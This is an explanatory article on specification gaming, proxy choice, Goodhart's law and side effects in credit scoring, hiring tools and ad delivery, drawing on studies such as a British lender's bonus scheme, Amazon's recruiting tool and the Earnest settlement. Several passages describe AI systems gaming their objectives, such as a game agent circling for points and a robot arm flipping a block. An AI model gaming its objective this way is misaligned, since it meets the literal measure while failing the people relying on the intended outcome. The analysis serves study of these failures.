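# Specification gaming and side effects in automated lending, hiring and ad delivery

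## What specification gaming and side effects mean in these systems

Lenders, employers and advertising platforms use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, who gets an interview and who sees an advertisement. Developers cannot express "a sound loan book" or "a good workforce" as a number, so they pick something they can measure, such as repayment within two years, resemblance to past hires, or clicks. The system is then optimised for that measure. AI safety, the field that studies harmful behaviour by automated systems, has two terms for what can go wrong. *Specification gaming* means satisfying the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome. A *side effect* is a consequence of optimisation that the objective does not include. Both terms come from work on robots and game-playing programs, so applying them to credit scores and job advertisements takes some care.

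### From data to decision

Developers train a credit model on records of past borrowers. Its inputs are facts that a lender could see on the day of application, such as payment history, balances and the age of the oldest account. The *outcome variable* is the recorded result that the model learns to predict, typically whether the borrower fell 90 days or more behind within the next two years. FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* describes a similar arrangement for the best-known US credit score, which the company builds from credit behaviour at two dates 24 months apart. The objective is predictive accuracy, so training adjusts the model until its estimated probabilities fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The lender then sets the decision rule. In an example from FICO, one car lender offers its lower rates above a score of 680 and another above 720.

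An applicant-screening tool takes in résumés, questionnaire answers or test results. Its outcome variable depends on the job. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) mentions number of sales for sales representatives, one-year retention for flight attendants and average client rating for tutors. Amazon's developers used past hiring instead. According to *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), they trained a tool on the résumés of people the company had already hired, so a high rating (out of five stars) meant that an applicant resembled those people. The objective is again to predict the outcome variable accurately. The employer's decision rule may be to invite the top-ranked applicants, reject everyone below a cut-off, or give the score to a recruiter as one consideration among several.

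Ad delivery is the platform's choice of which eligible users see an advertisement, after the advertiser has written it, set a budget and chosen an audience. The inputs are the user's past behaviour on the platform and the features of the advertisement. The outcome variable is a result that the advertiser asked for and the platform can log, often a click. The model estimates how likely each user is to click, and the platform combines that estimate with the advertiser's bid in an auction for ad space on the screen. The objective is to maximise the logged result and the revenue that follows it. Unlike the typical credit model, ad delivery keeps learning from the results of its own choices, day by day.

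Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels of specification that apply to all of these systems. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants, the *design specification* is the objective the designer builds in, and the *revealed specification* is what the system does in use. For a lender, the ideal specification might be loans that customers can afford and that earn a return over the life of the loan, while the design specification is a delinquency flag at 24 months. The revealed specification is visible only in the record of who got money, on what terms and with what result.

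### Proxy, specification gaming, side effect

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the intended goal. Writers on discrimination often use the word differently, for an input such as a postcode that carries information about race. "Stand-in for a protected trait" is a clearer name for that kind of input. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* distinguishes several ways in which a proxy can simplify a goal. It may measure only some of what matters, as when a lender records repayment but not the hardship borrowers went through to repay. It may measure the right things but give them the wrong weights. Or it may measure something else that designers hope will track the goal, as clicks often track interest in a job.

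In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their standard example is a robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking the block up and placing it was hard, so the arm flipped it over, which also raised the bottom face. They blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which had worked correctly.

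Side effects have another source, which is that an objective is in effect indifferent to anything it leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) imagines a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. Because the reward doesn't depend on the vase, the robot will break it if doing so saves even a little time. Unlike in the Lego case, the box still arrives, so a side effect can occur even when the task is completely successful.

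Neth examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which resources are limited and increasing any good uses some of them. When the proxy reaches its maximum, every feature it leaves out is at its lowest possible value, because the optimiser could have converted anything above that minimum into more of the proxy. Total value does not necessarily fall. Neth's worked example has two goods of equal worth, which can be read here as repayment and borrowers' financial security. The best attainable mix is about 3.32 units of each, but maximising repayment alone gives 4.25 units of repayment and no security. Starting from 3 units of each, total value falls from 6 to 4.25; starting from 2 units of each, it rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. The size of the harm depends on the starting values and on how low the uncounted features can go.

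### What does not count as gaming

The US bank regulator FDIC (2024) describes a prediction error in which a model wrongly suggests that applicants with a given score meet the bank's risk criteria, the bank lends to them, and losses run higher than estimated. The objective is sound, but the model fails to meet it. Amodei and colleagues describe a wrong objective as one that leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". More data and a better model should fix a prediction error but will not fix a bad proxy, and they may increase the harm because a stronger optimiser pursues the proxy further.

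Deliberate discrimination also falls outside specification gaming, because the system does what its operator intended. For example, a manager might commission a filter to keep out older applicants. Rudner and Toner point out more generally that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm when its designer is malicious or indifferent.

Approval rates or error rates may differ by race or sex even when the outcome variable is exactly what the lender cares about. A score is calibrated if, among people rated at 10% risk, about 10% default, whichever group they belong to. Wang and colleagues cite mathematical results showing that when two groups default at different rates, no calibrated score (short of perfect prediction) can also give them equal false positive rates. Such a gap may be unjust, and under the legal theory of disparate impact a neutral rule can be unlawful because of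 its effect on a protected group, but the gap alone does not show that the proxy has diverged from the goal. Sometimes, though, a disparity is a symptom of a bad measure. Wang and colleagues note that students' ratings of their instructors are notoriously biased, so a tutoring company that hires for predicted ratings will reproduce its clients' prejudices in its choice of tutors. Gaming can also occur without any disparity, when the system serves every group equally badly.

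### Four ways a proxy fails

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this effect. The examples below are invented.

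**Regressional.** An employer gives 1,000 applicants a test and hires the top scorer. The test measures ability plus luck, so picking the highest score picks for both. Write $G$ for true quality, $X$ for noise and $M = G + X$ for the score. Let $G$ and $X$ be independent, centred on zero and normally distributed with equal variance. Now take a candidate who scored 2. Quality and noise are interchangeable in this set-up, so the score gives no reason to credit more of the 2 to one than to the other. Their expected values must therefore be equal, and they must add up to 2. Each is 1. In general,

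$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{m}{2}$$

The expected true quality is half the measured score. If the distributions of quality and noise have equal variance but different shapes, half the score is still the best straight-line estimate, but it is not exact at every score. If the noise were normal with three times the variance of quality, the expected quality would be a quarter of the score.

The employer will tend to get a weaker hire than the score suggests, though usually not a disastrous one. Measured in standard deviations of true quality, the top score among 1,000 applicants will average about 4.6, and the true quality of the applicant who earned it will average about 2.3. The best applicant in the pool averages about 3.2. Hiring by score is still better than hiring at random, because applicants with higher scores are better on average.

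That reassurance depends on how the noise is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same equation with other distributions. They find that if extreme errors are more common than extreme quality, the highest scores come mostly from errors. In one case, further selection stops helping, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. In the strong version, where the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, selecting harder on the measure lowers the goal. They derive a rough rule from this that with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting more narrowly than about the top half can be counterproductive, and that selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

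Hiring tools fall far short of that. Wang and colleagues report accuracy figures of 0.68 to 0.81 for the vendor HireVue, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. These figures are not correlations and can't be directly converted to them. They also measure agreement with the recorded performance metric, which is only a proxy.

An **extremal** failure occurs when selecting for high scores leads outside the range where a pattern was observed to hold. For example, a lender's past customers repaid more often if they had more credit accounts in good standing, and nearly all of them had between one and eight accounts. The lender's model adds points for every further account, so it ranks a few applicants with twenty-five accounts at the top, including some who are paying one card with another. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In one, the model was always too simple,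 but the error matters only at the extremes. In the other, the relationship itself changes past some point.

**Causal** failure requires someone to intervene, whereas selection alone can cause regressional and extremal failure. For example, a platform's operator notices that people who click on job advertisements often go on to apply. To raise clicks, the operator moves the advertisements to where a scrolling thumb tends to land. Clicks double but applications stay the same, because the extra clicks don't reflect interest in the jobs.

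In **adversarial** failures, a second party with its own aims exploits the measure. For example, a résumé-writing service works out that a screening tool rewards wording from the job description, and pastes that wording into every client's résumé. Match scores rise and no longer separate suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. The mechanics may resemble any of the other failures, but here the second party will try again after each repair.

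### Whose intention

Specification gaming is defined relative to an intended outcome, and in these industries several parties have their own intentions for the same system. Suppose an employer advertises a warehouse supervisor job on a platform that maximises clicks. The advertisement gets clicks and the platform collects its fee, so the system meets the platform's goal. But the employer wanted qualified applicants, and the people who clicked were only browsing. A woman who would have taken the job never saw the advertisement, because women had seldom clicked on similar ones. Legislators who banned sex discrimination in recruitment presumably did not intend her to be excluded in this way.

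Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish *direct alignment*, in which a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, from *social alignment*, in which its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone the system affects. In their example of a failure of direct alignment, a developer who wants an unbiased résumé screener removes race from its data, but the system infers race from names, addresses and schools. Social alignment fails in their example of a developer who maximises engagement on a social network, learns that this causes political polarisation, and carries on.

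This distinction is hard to apply. Korinek and Balwit reuse the same engagement model as a case of direct misalignment, except that the developer is now dismayed by what he finds. Rudner and Toner, discussing real platforms, assume that the ideal was "presumably" engagement without radicalised users, which puts the fault in the specification. So the diagnosis can depend on what a company intended, which outsiders can rarely check and the company has reason to describe generously afterwards.

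The workable course is to name the party whose intention counts each time. A click-maximising system may game the employer's goal, serve the platform's, and have a side effect on the user. Counting only the operator's intention would keep the term precise, but it would let an operator define harm away by never having wanted anything more than clicks. If everybody's intention counted, almost any system would be gaming something. The choice of party also affects the remedy. Where a system fails its own operator, the operator has every reason to fix it, and a better outcome variable may be enough. Where it serves the operator at others' expense, Korinek and Balwit look to norms, law and regulation, because the conflict is between people and engineering cannot remove it.

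### Where the term strains

The well-known agents that gamed their specifications did something close to searching for loopholes, but most of the systems described here do not. In the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, an agent that earned points for hitting green blocks along the track ended up circling and hitting the same blocks repeatedly without finishing the race. It could try a move, receive the reward and repeat the move. Developers instead fit a credit model to old records, and it returns a number without trying any moves of its own.

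The term still applies, because training is itself a search. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters step by step and keeps whatever improves the fit, whether or not the developer would approve of the reason. Under the definition by Krakovna and colleagues, specification gaming occurs when a system satisfies its stated objective without achieving the intended outcome. The system doesn't have to be cunning, or even be an agent that acts over time. A screening tool meets the definition if it reproduces an employer's past hires when the employer wanted strong candidates.

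Some researchers use the term more narrowly. Krakovna's 2018 collection, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, calls the category "somewhat vague" and reserves it for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Rudner and Toner describe Amazon's résumé tool as misspecification, and keep "gaming" for techniques that have nothing to do with what the operator wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, makes a similar distinction formally. Reward misspecification occurs whenever the proxy ranks outcomes differently from the true objective. For reward hacking, a near-synonym of specification gaming, the survey cites the stricter condition that optimising the proxy must lower expected performance on the true objective. The noisy employment test above is an imperfect measure, but it has not been gamed in this sense, because expected quality keeps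 rising with the score. Krakovna and colleagues concede that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum with no objective way to tell the good from the bad, and many cases in lending and hiring fall somewhere in the middle.

Of the three systems, ad delivery is most like a game-playing agent. It shows ads, observes the clicks and adjusts, and its choices can change the people it is measuring. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple recommender whose suggestions shift its user's preferences, and found the strong form of Goodhart's law even in that setting. They add that tests on a fixed dataset cannot detect this kind of feedback. In credit and hiring, where the model is fixed, it is mostly people who look for loopholes, such as an applicant who learns what the score rewards or a loan officer with a target to meet.

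## Choosing the outcome to predict

Somebody has to choose what a model predicts before applicants or loan officers can look for loopholes in it. In a lender's records, the chosen outcome is one column, with a value for each past borrower.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses Barocas and Selbst's terms for this step. Developers pick a *target variable* (the outcome variable) and then *class labels*, which sort its values into categories such as "good" and "bad". This is easy for a spam filter because people mostly agree on which messages are spam, but they agree much less on which employees are good. A company might label an employee good if she is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, that label puts them at a disadvantage, even if they do better than their colleagues in other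 respects.

### What each choice leaves out

A lender might choose to predict default within 12 months. This outcome is known fairly soon, so the lender can train on recent loans, but it misses later defaults and any hardship borrowers endure to make their payments. Lifetime profit covers the whole relationship and is closer to what a lender's owners want. But it includes late fees and interest on repeat borrowing, so a customer who pays late for two years, with a fee each time, can be more profitable than one who clears the debt on schedule. Switching from default to profit can therefore give the lender a better proxy for its own goals but a worse one for the borrower's interests.

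Employers have more outcomes to choose from than lenders, but none as clear-cut as a missed payment. Past hiring decisions are plentiful because every past applicant has one, but they record what recruiters thought of applicants, not how well those people worked. A good candidate whom a recruiter rejected is therefore labelled as a bad one. Employers can also use tenure, but a one-year retention flag treats someone whom a competitor poached in month ten the same as someone who was fired that month. It also favours people who stay because they have nowhere else to go.

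Manager ratings are at least about the work, but they reflect one person's opinion of it. Wang and colleagues cite research on how subjective these ratings are, and on how single metrics miss the way employees treat customers and whether they help coworkers. Behavior that a metric misses can also hurt the outcome it measures. For example, a company that hires the people it expects to close the most sales may sell less in the long run if they are rude to customers or hard to work with.

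Sometimes no available label is defensible. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), a study of models that predict neurological recovery after cardiac arrest, describes cases where several labels exist, but each rests on assumptions that are either unknowable or known to be false. The same problem could arise in hiring if an employee left after four months to care for a parent. Nobody can know whether she would have been a good hire, yet the developer must assign her a label or drop her from the data, and either choice affects what the model learns.

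### A ranking that flips

Suppose a lender offers two types of loan, which borrowers repay over 36 months. The figures are invented.

| Loan type | Defaults by month 12 | Defaults by month 36 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 15% |
| B | 6% | 9% |

A model correctly estimates the risk of default within 12 months as 4% for type A loans and 6% for type B loans. A lender that accepts only risks under 5% makes A loans and refuses B loans. By month 36, 150 of 1,000 A loans will have defaulted, compared with 90 of 1,000 B loans if the lender had made those instead. More data would only make the lender more certain of the 12-month estimates, which were already correct.

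Most type A defaults happen after month 12, so the column doesn't record them. Of the 960 type A loans still in good standing at month 12, 110 (11.5%) default later, compared with 30 of 940 (3.2%) for type B. This could happen if type A loans have low payments that rise after the first year, while type B loans go to people with irregular incomes who tend to default early or not at all. If the later defaults arrive at a steady rate, both types reach a cumulative default rate of 6.75% at month 18. Any window that closes between months 12 and 18 then ranks the two types in the wrong order. The 24-month window that FICO uses would rank them correctly.

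An early default costs the lender more than a late one, so even a count of defaults over 36 months doesn't measure how much money is lost. Suppose each loan is for £1,000, borrowers repay the principal in equal monthly instalments, and the lender recovers nothing after a default. If first-year defaults happen on average at month 6 and later ones at month 24, the lender loses about £833 on each early default and £333 on each late one. The A loans then lose £70,000 and the B loans £60,000. Type B has 40% fewer defaults but loses only 14% less money. If the later defaults came at month 30 on average, the lender would lose about £167 on each, and type A would again be cheaper.

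Lenders have good reason to prefer the short window. To train a model on 36-month outcomes, a lender needs loans that are at least three years old, and it made those loans to different customers in a different economy.

### A lender that paid for the short-run measure

*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) documents a mismatch of this kind at a British firm that made small unsecured loans to people with poor credit records, at interest rates averaging about 600%. First loans averaged just under £300, with weekly payments over about five and a half months. In the firm's 24 branches, loan examiners interviewed first-time applicants and decided on the spot whether to approve them, but had no say over the amount, rate or schedule. The study covers 45,507 first-time applications that 254 examiners handled between May 2012 and December 2014.

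An examiner's bonus rose with the number of loans issued and fell with the number in default within the first few months. The firm wanted long-run profit, which the study measures as a customer's total payments minus the total lent to them, over the first loan and any later ones. Much of that profit came from customers who kept borrowing. After a month in good standing, a borrower could top the loan back up to its original amount. The number of top-ups explained 34% of the variation in long-run profit, against about 25% for repayment of the original loan. The firm did not pay examiners for long-run profit, and Dobbie and colleagues think it probably could not have, because staff turnover over six months was 62%.

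Their model shows how such a bonus can hurt some groups more than others. Let $L$ be the long-run profit that an examiner expects from an applicant, and let $\beta_g$ be the degree to which long-run profit shows up in the short-run measure for group $g$. If $b$ is the bonus rate and $t$ is the cost that the examiner attaches to approving a loan, the examiner approves when $b\,\beta_g L \ge t$. An applicant from group $g$ therefore needs an expected profit of at least

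$$L^*_g = \frac{t}{b\,\beta_g}$$

People with volatile incomes may miss early payments and still become profitable customers. Their $\beta_g$ is low, so they need a higher expected profit to be approved. If $t/b$ is £100, applicants from a group with a $\beta_g$ of 0.5 need an expected profit of £200, and those from a group with a $\beta_g$ of 0.25 need £400, even though the examiner is not prejudiced against either group.

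To test this, the researchers looked at marginal applicants, whom a lenient examiner would approve and a strict one would refuse. The branches assigned applicants to examiners by blind rotation, so examiners in the same branch saw comparable people, and differences in strictness worked much like an experiment. Marginal native-born applicants brought in £197 of long-run profit, and marginal immigrants brought in £570 more. Marginal younger applicants brought in £340, and older ones £348 more. Profit hardly differed between marginal men and women. A firm maximising profit would have approved more immigrants and older people until those gaps closed. Simple prejudice is a less likely explanation, because the firm matched immigrants with examiners of the same ethnic background.

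The same comparison found no statistically significant gap in early default, the measure behind the bonus, for any group. The difference for immigrants was only 2.5 percentage points. The evidence against a gap is weaker for older applicants. They defaulted 14.4 points less often than younger ones, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. If a gap of that size were real, it would mean that examiners were too strict with older people even by their own measure.

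The pattern of refusals is more persuasive. Dobbie and colleagues divided examiners into fifths by leniency and compared the most lenient fifth with the next. The second group's refusal rate was 8.5 percentage points higher. The firm paid examiners to avoid defaults, and they were fairly good at it. The extra refusals cut the default rate by 2.3 points, about half of what a machine-learning model could have achieved with the same number of refusals. But they lowered long-run profit by £29 per applicant, whereas a model choosing whom to refuse by predicted profit would have raised it by £38. Even refusing people at random would have been more profitable than the examiners' choices.

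The study estimates that if the firm had approved applicants by predicted long-run profit, it would have earned £163 (61%) more per applicant on marginal decisions and £55 (21%) more per applicant overall. The researchers found no evidence that this rule was biased by nationality, age or sex. But the size of the gain depends on strong assumptions. Nobody knows how much profit applicants who got no loan would have produced, so the calculation uses the model's own predictions and treats them as correct. The profit figure also leaves out the cost of serving each customer.

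All of this measures success by what the firm intended. It is unclear whether the immigrants and older people who were refused loans lost anything, since Dobbie and colleagues regard the effect of high-cost credit on borrowers' welfare as largely unknown. A rule trained on long-run profit would favor applicants likely to keep topping up a loan at 600% interest. Such a rule could correct the lender's proxy but also harm borrowers, a side effect that the lender would record as profit.

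### Amazon's recruiting tool

The most famous hiring example has much weaker evidence behind it. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relies on five anonymous sources and includes no test results that an outsider could check.

According to these sources, Amazon's team began work in 2014 and built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models learned from ten years of résumés sent to the company, mostly by men, and tracked about 50,000 terms. They gave little weight to skills that most applicants listed, such as programming languages, and favoured verbs like "executed" and "captured", which are more common on male engineers' résumés. They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. By 2015 the company had noticed that the models'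 ratings of candidates for technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

Dastin does not specify what outcome the models predicted. Rudner and Toner later described the résumés as belonging to people Amazon had already hired, which would make past hiring the outcome. On that reading, a preference for men's wording followed from the objective. The engineers edited the models to treat the offending terms neutrally but did not change the outcome variable. Dastin's sources said the edits did not guarantee that the models would avoid other discriminatory ways of sorting candidates. Fortune (2018), retelling the story the same day, made the stronger claim that the team had decided the problem was impossible to stop.

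The sources also described a second fault, in which problems with the data led the tool to recommend unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random. In the trade press, Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) gave a similar reason for the project's end, reporting that the tool never returned strong candidates. This makes the case a poor textbook example of specification gaming, since a model that picks people almost at random may simply have learned very little. Dastin's account describes both faults but gives no way to tell how much each contributed.

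Executives lost hope in the project, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company told Reuters that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at them but did not rely on them alone. *Recruiter* understood that the tool never left its trial phase. Dastin identifies no applicant who missed out on a job because of it.

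### Checking the outcome variable against a second outcome

A developer can test an outcome variable if some other record lies closer to the goal, even one that is too slow or expensive to collect for everybody. The test takes people to whom the model gave the same score and compares them on that second outcome. Write $R$ for the score, $Y$ for the outcome variable and $H$ for the second outcome. A score can be equally well calibrated for $Y$ in groups 1 and 2 while

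$$E[H \mid R,\ \text{group 1}] \neq E[H \mid R,\ \text{group 2}]$$

In that case the model predicts the recorded outcome properly for both groups, and the fault lies in the choice of outcome.

The method comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined a commercial tool that picked out patients for extra care. The tool was meant to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted medical costs. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The health system marked patients who scored above the 97th percentile for automatic enrolment. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The gap arises because unequal access to care leads the health system to spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated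 replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the marginal patients were equally healthy, according to a summary by NIHCM, a US health-care foundation. In the simulation, the Black share of the selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Such a comparison can also use groups that are not defined by race. For the two loan types above, the second outcome would be default by month 36. Among individual loans that the model rates at 5%, those of type A would go on to default more often. Dobbie and colleagues made a similar comparison using predicted values. At the same predicted risk of early default, predicted profits were £38 higher for immigrants than for native-born applicants and £24 higher for older applicants than for younger ones, but did not differ between men and women. An employer could ask reviewers who have not seen the scores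 to assess the work of recent hires with equal predicted retention.

The second outcome may also be flawed. A chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so patients with less access to care can look healthier than they are. In the health-care study, this would make the true gap larger than the measured one. Comparing groups also does not reveal a proxy that fails everyone equally, so the developer should check whether the second outcome improves with the score at all. Lenders and employers can usually observe the second outcome only for people they accepted. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that tests on approved borrowers misstate a credit model's accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

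When several outcomes are available, comparing them can help in choosing one before anyone trains a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for this and tests it on 1,024 patients, 3% of a health-care dataset, comparing total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. The method's developers report that this small sample was enough to identify the outcome with the least racial bias. They were testing their own method on a problem the earlier study had already answered.

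### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues doubt that better outcome variables can fix the approach. They use the term *predictive optimisation* for systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and make decisions about those people based on the predictions. They call such systems presumptively illegitimate. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight closely, including HireVue's hiring assessments and the lending model of the US company Upstart. They raise seven objections and claim at least partial evidence for each one in all eight cases.

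The gap between the outcome variable and the goal is one of seven objections that Wang and colleagues raise. They also object that training data rarely match the people a tool is later applied to, that individual lives are hard to predict, that error rates differ between groups, that proper appeals would use up the savings from automation, and that people adapt to the score. Their last objection is that even a perfect forecast of the right outcome does not settle what to do. For example, charging a risky borrower more makes default more likely, and standard training does not account for that effect.

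Defenders of prediction answer this last objection with an argument that Wang and colleagues take from Kleinberg and co-authors, who compare many policy decisions to carrying an umbrella. The umbrella has no effect on the rain, so a forecast is enough to make the decision. Wang and colleagues reply that they have met no real case in which a forecast alone was enough to find the best intervention. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) makes a related point about models that flag people for outreach, showing that choosing between them solely by standard measures of predictive accuracy is suboptimal for the programme they serve.

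Wang and colleagues think developers cannot engineer these faults away, because each objection arises at a step that every developer has to take. Experiments could measure how a decision affects people, but for loans the results may take years, and the system would lose the plug-and-play convenience that made it attractive. They conclude that developers should have to justify a system before deploying it, and should not deploy it if they cannot. Their argument does not cover a model that copies recruiters' past decisions, as Amazon's may have done. They class that as "automating judgment" and say it inherits every limitation of human judgement except inconsistency.

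Like models, people rely on proxies. A recruiter cannot observe future performance either, and may go by the applicant's university or manner in an interview. Wang and colleagues concede that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that it is arbitrary because nobody has to spell out its goals. The loan examiners in Dobbie and colleagues' study pursued a bonus at the expense of profit, and an applicant's chance of getting a loan differed by 36 percentage points between the strictest and the most lenient of them. A model's outcome variable is at least written down, so an auditor can find it and a firm can replace it.

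The British lender's case also shows that machine learning does not explain the whole improvement. With the same number of refusals, a model trained to predict early default would have lowered the default rate by only 2.5 points more than the examiners did, and the firm would still have been pursuing the wrong measure. The large gains in profit came from a model trained on a different outcome. The firm might have achieved some of these gains by changing the bonus, if its staff had stayed long enough. Simple formulas are another alternative to intuition. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that such formulas, which a person can work out by hand, match machine-learning models on a range of tasks.

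The reply therefore counters a general preference for human judgement, but it doesn't meet the demand for justification. A lender could partly meet it by showing how borrowers with equal scores fared after the outcome window closed. Accuracy figures for 12-month default would not be enough, because the model in the loan example predicted 12-month default perfectly.

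## Inputs that predict for the wrong reasons

A sound outcome variable still leaves open how a model predicts it. During training, a model gives weight to any input that tracks the recorded outcome in past data, even if the input has nothing to do with the quality that the lender or employer is looking for. Machine-learning researchers call such an input a *shortcut*. A test on further records of the same kind will not expose a shortcut, because the correlation holds in those records too. The trouble comes with applicants who don't fit the pattern, or when the pattern changes.

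A shortcut is not always a stand-in for a protected trait. The typeface of a résumé might happen to correlate with past hiring decisions but carry no information about race, sex, age or disability. Income helps predict repayment for a good reason, since people repay loans out of it, but it also carries information about race wherever incomes differ by race. Some inputs, such as the name of a college, can be both shortcuts and stand-ins.

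### Two colleges

In this invented example, a lender has records for 2,000 past borrowers, 1,000 from North College and 1,000 from South College. Repayment depends on whether a borrower has savings to fall back on. Of those with savings 5% default, and of those without savings 20% default, whichever college they went to. But 800 of the North borrowers have savings, compared with 400 of the South borrowers. The application form asks about college and not about savings, so the model learns the average default rate for each college:

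$$\text{North: } 0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 8\%$$

$$\text{South: } 0.4 \times 5\% + 0.6 \times 20\% = 14\%$$

Both figures are correct. If the lender accepts only risks under 10%, it approves everyone from North and nobody from South. It therefore turns away 400 South applicants whose true risk is 5% and lends to 200 North applicants whose true risk is 20%.

Suppose 200 of the North borrowers and 600 of the South borrowers are Black, the rest are White, and Black and White borrowers at the same college are equally likely to have savings. The table compares the college rule with a rule that approves everyone who has savings.

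| Rule | Loans | Defaults | Black borrowers approved | White borrowers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 25% | 67% |
| Savings | 1,200 | 60 (5%) | 50% | 67% |

Deleting race from the lender's data would not change any decisions. Race adds nothing to the prediction once the model has the college, so the model would give it no weight anyway. In other datasets, race does improve the prediction. Deleting it then removes its direct effect, but training shifts some of its weight to correlated inputs.

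Several weak stand-ins for race can together make a strong one. The odds that a South borrower is Black are 600 to 400, or 1.5 to 1. If people from a certain postcode are four times as common among Black borrowers as among White borrowers at the same college, the odds for a South borrower from that postcode rise to 6 to 1, a probability of 86%.

With the savings rule, the lender makes more loans and has fewer defaults, and the gap in approval rates narrows from 42 percentage points to 17. The remaining gap comes from unequal savings rather than from a shortcut.

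The lender could defend the college rule by pointing out that, without any information on savings or college, it would put everyone's risk at 11% and lend to nobody, whereas knowing the college lets it make 1,000 loans within its limit. That defence is weak if the lender could simply have asked about savings. It also depends on the mix of students at each college staying the same. If South begins to attract richer students and 800 in every 1,000 have savings, its students' true default rate falls to 8%, but the model will still predict 14% and the lender will keep refusing them.

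### The Earnest settlement

Earnest Operations, a US student lender, scored applicants partly on how former students of their college had repaid their loans. In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with the company in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which is the agreement itself, sets out the state's allegations and the company's commitments.

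Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate, the US Department of Education's figure for the average rate of loan defaults associated with each college. A higher score from the model brought a better interest rate. The state alleged that using the Cohort Default Rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than White applicants, and that each use violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending.

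Staff at Earnest, not an algorithm, chose this input and the model's other variables and weights, on the hypothesis that they would predict default. According to the Attorney General's Office, the company had no firm procedure for checking whether they did, and never tested its models for disparate impact. The state also alleged that Earnest built a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the later model could have picked up the effect of the college rate from its outcome variable, even without using the rate as an input.

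The law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and Earnest's staff picked those reasons from a drop-down menu. The state alleged that some versions of the menu omitted educational variables that the models used, so staff selected another reason. Applicants would therefore have had trouble finding out that these variables had been used. The state separately alleged that underwriters could override the models without written rules, and that Earnest automatically refused anyone without at least a green card.

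Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to keep the Cohort Default Rate and school rank out of all current and future models. It also agreed to end the immigration rule, test its models every year and after events such as an update, and report to the state on its compliance. The company denied the allegations and any violation of law. Under its terms, the agreement is not an admission, and no court ruled on the claims.

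The agreement gives no approval rates by race, so the size of the alleged effect is unknown. It also doesn't show how well the college rate predicted default among Earnest's own borrowers. The case is therefore better evidence about stand-ins for race than about shortcuts. The ban on two inputs still allows others that Earnest's models used, such as degree type. The yearly tests matter more than the ban because they can detect a disparity whichever input causes it.

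### Glasses and a bookshelf

In 2021 journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, tested a hiring tool that gave applicants personality scores based on a video. The scores changed when the person on screen wore glasses or when a bookshelf appeared in the background, although neither changes an applicant's personality.

If the developer of such a tool gets personality labels from people who watched strangers on video and rated them, the labels will include whatever those raters believe about people who wear glasses or own books. The bookshelf then predicts the raters' impression rather than the applicant's personality. The journalists' test shows that irrelevant inputs affected the scores, but not how often this kept anyone from getting a job.

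### Résumés written by a language model

Much of the recent research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An employer can use one to screen applicants without training it on any hiring records, by giving it a résumé and an instruction, called a prompt, that asks for a verdict. The model then has no data on how the employer's past hires performed, so its verdict isn't tied to job performance. Because the model's input is the whole text, both the facts and the writing style can affect the verdict.

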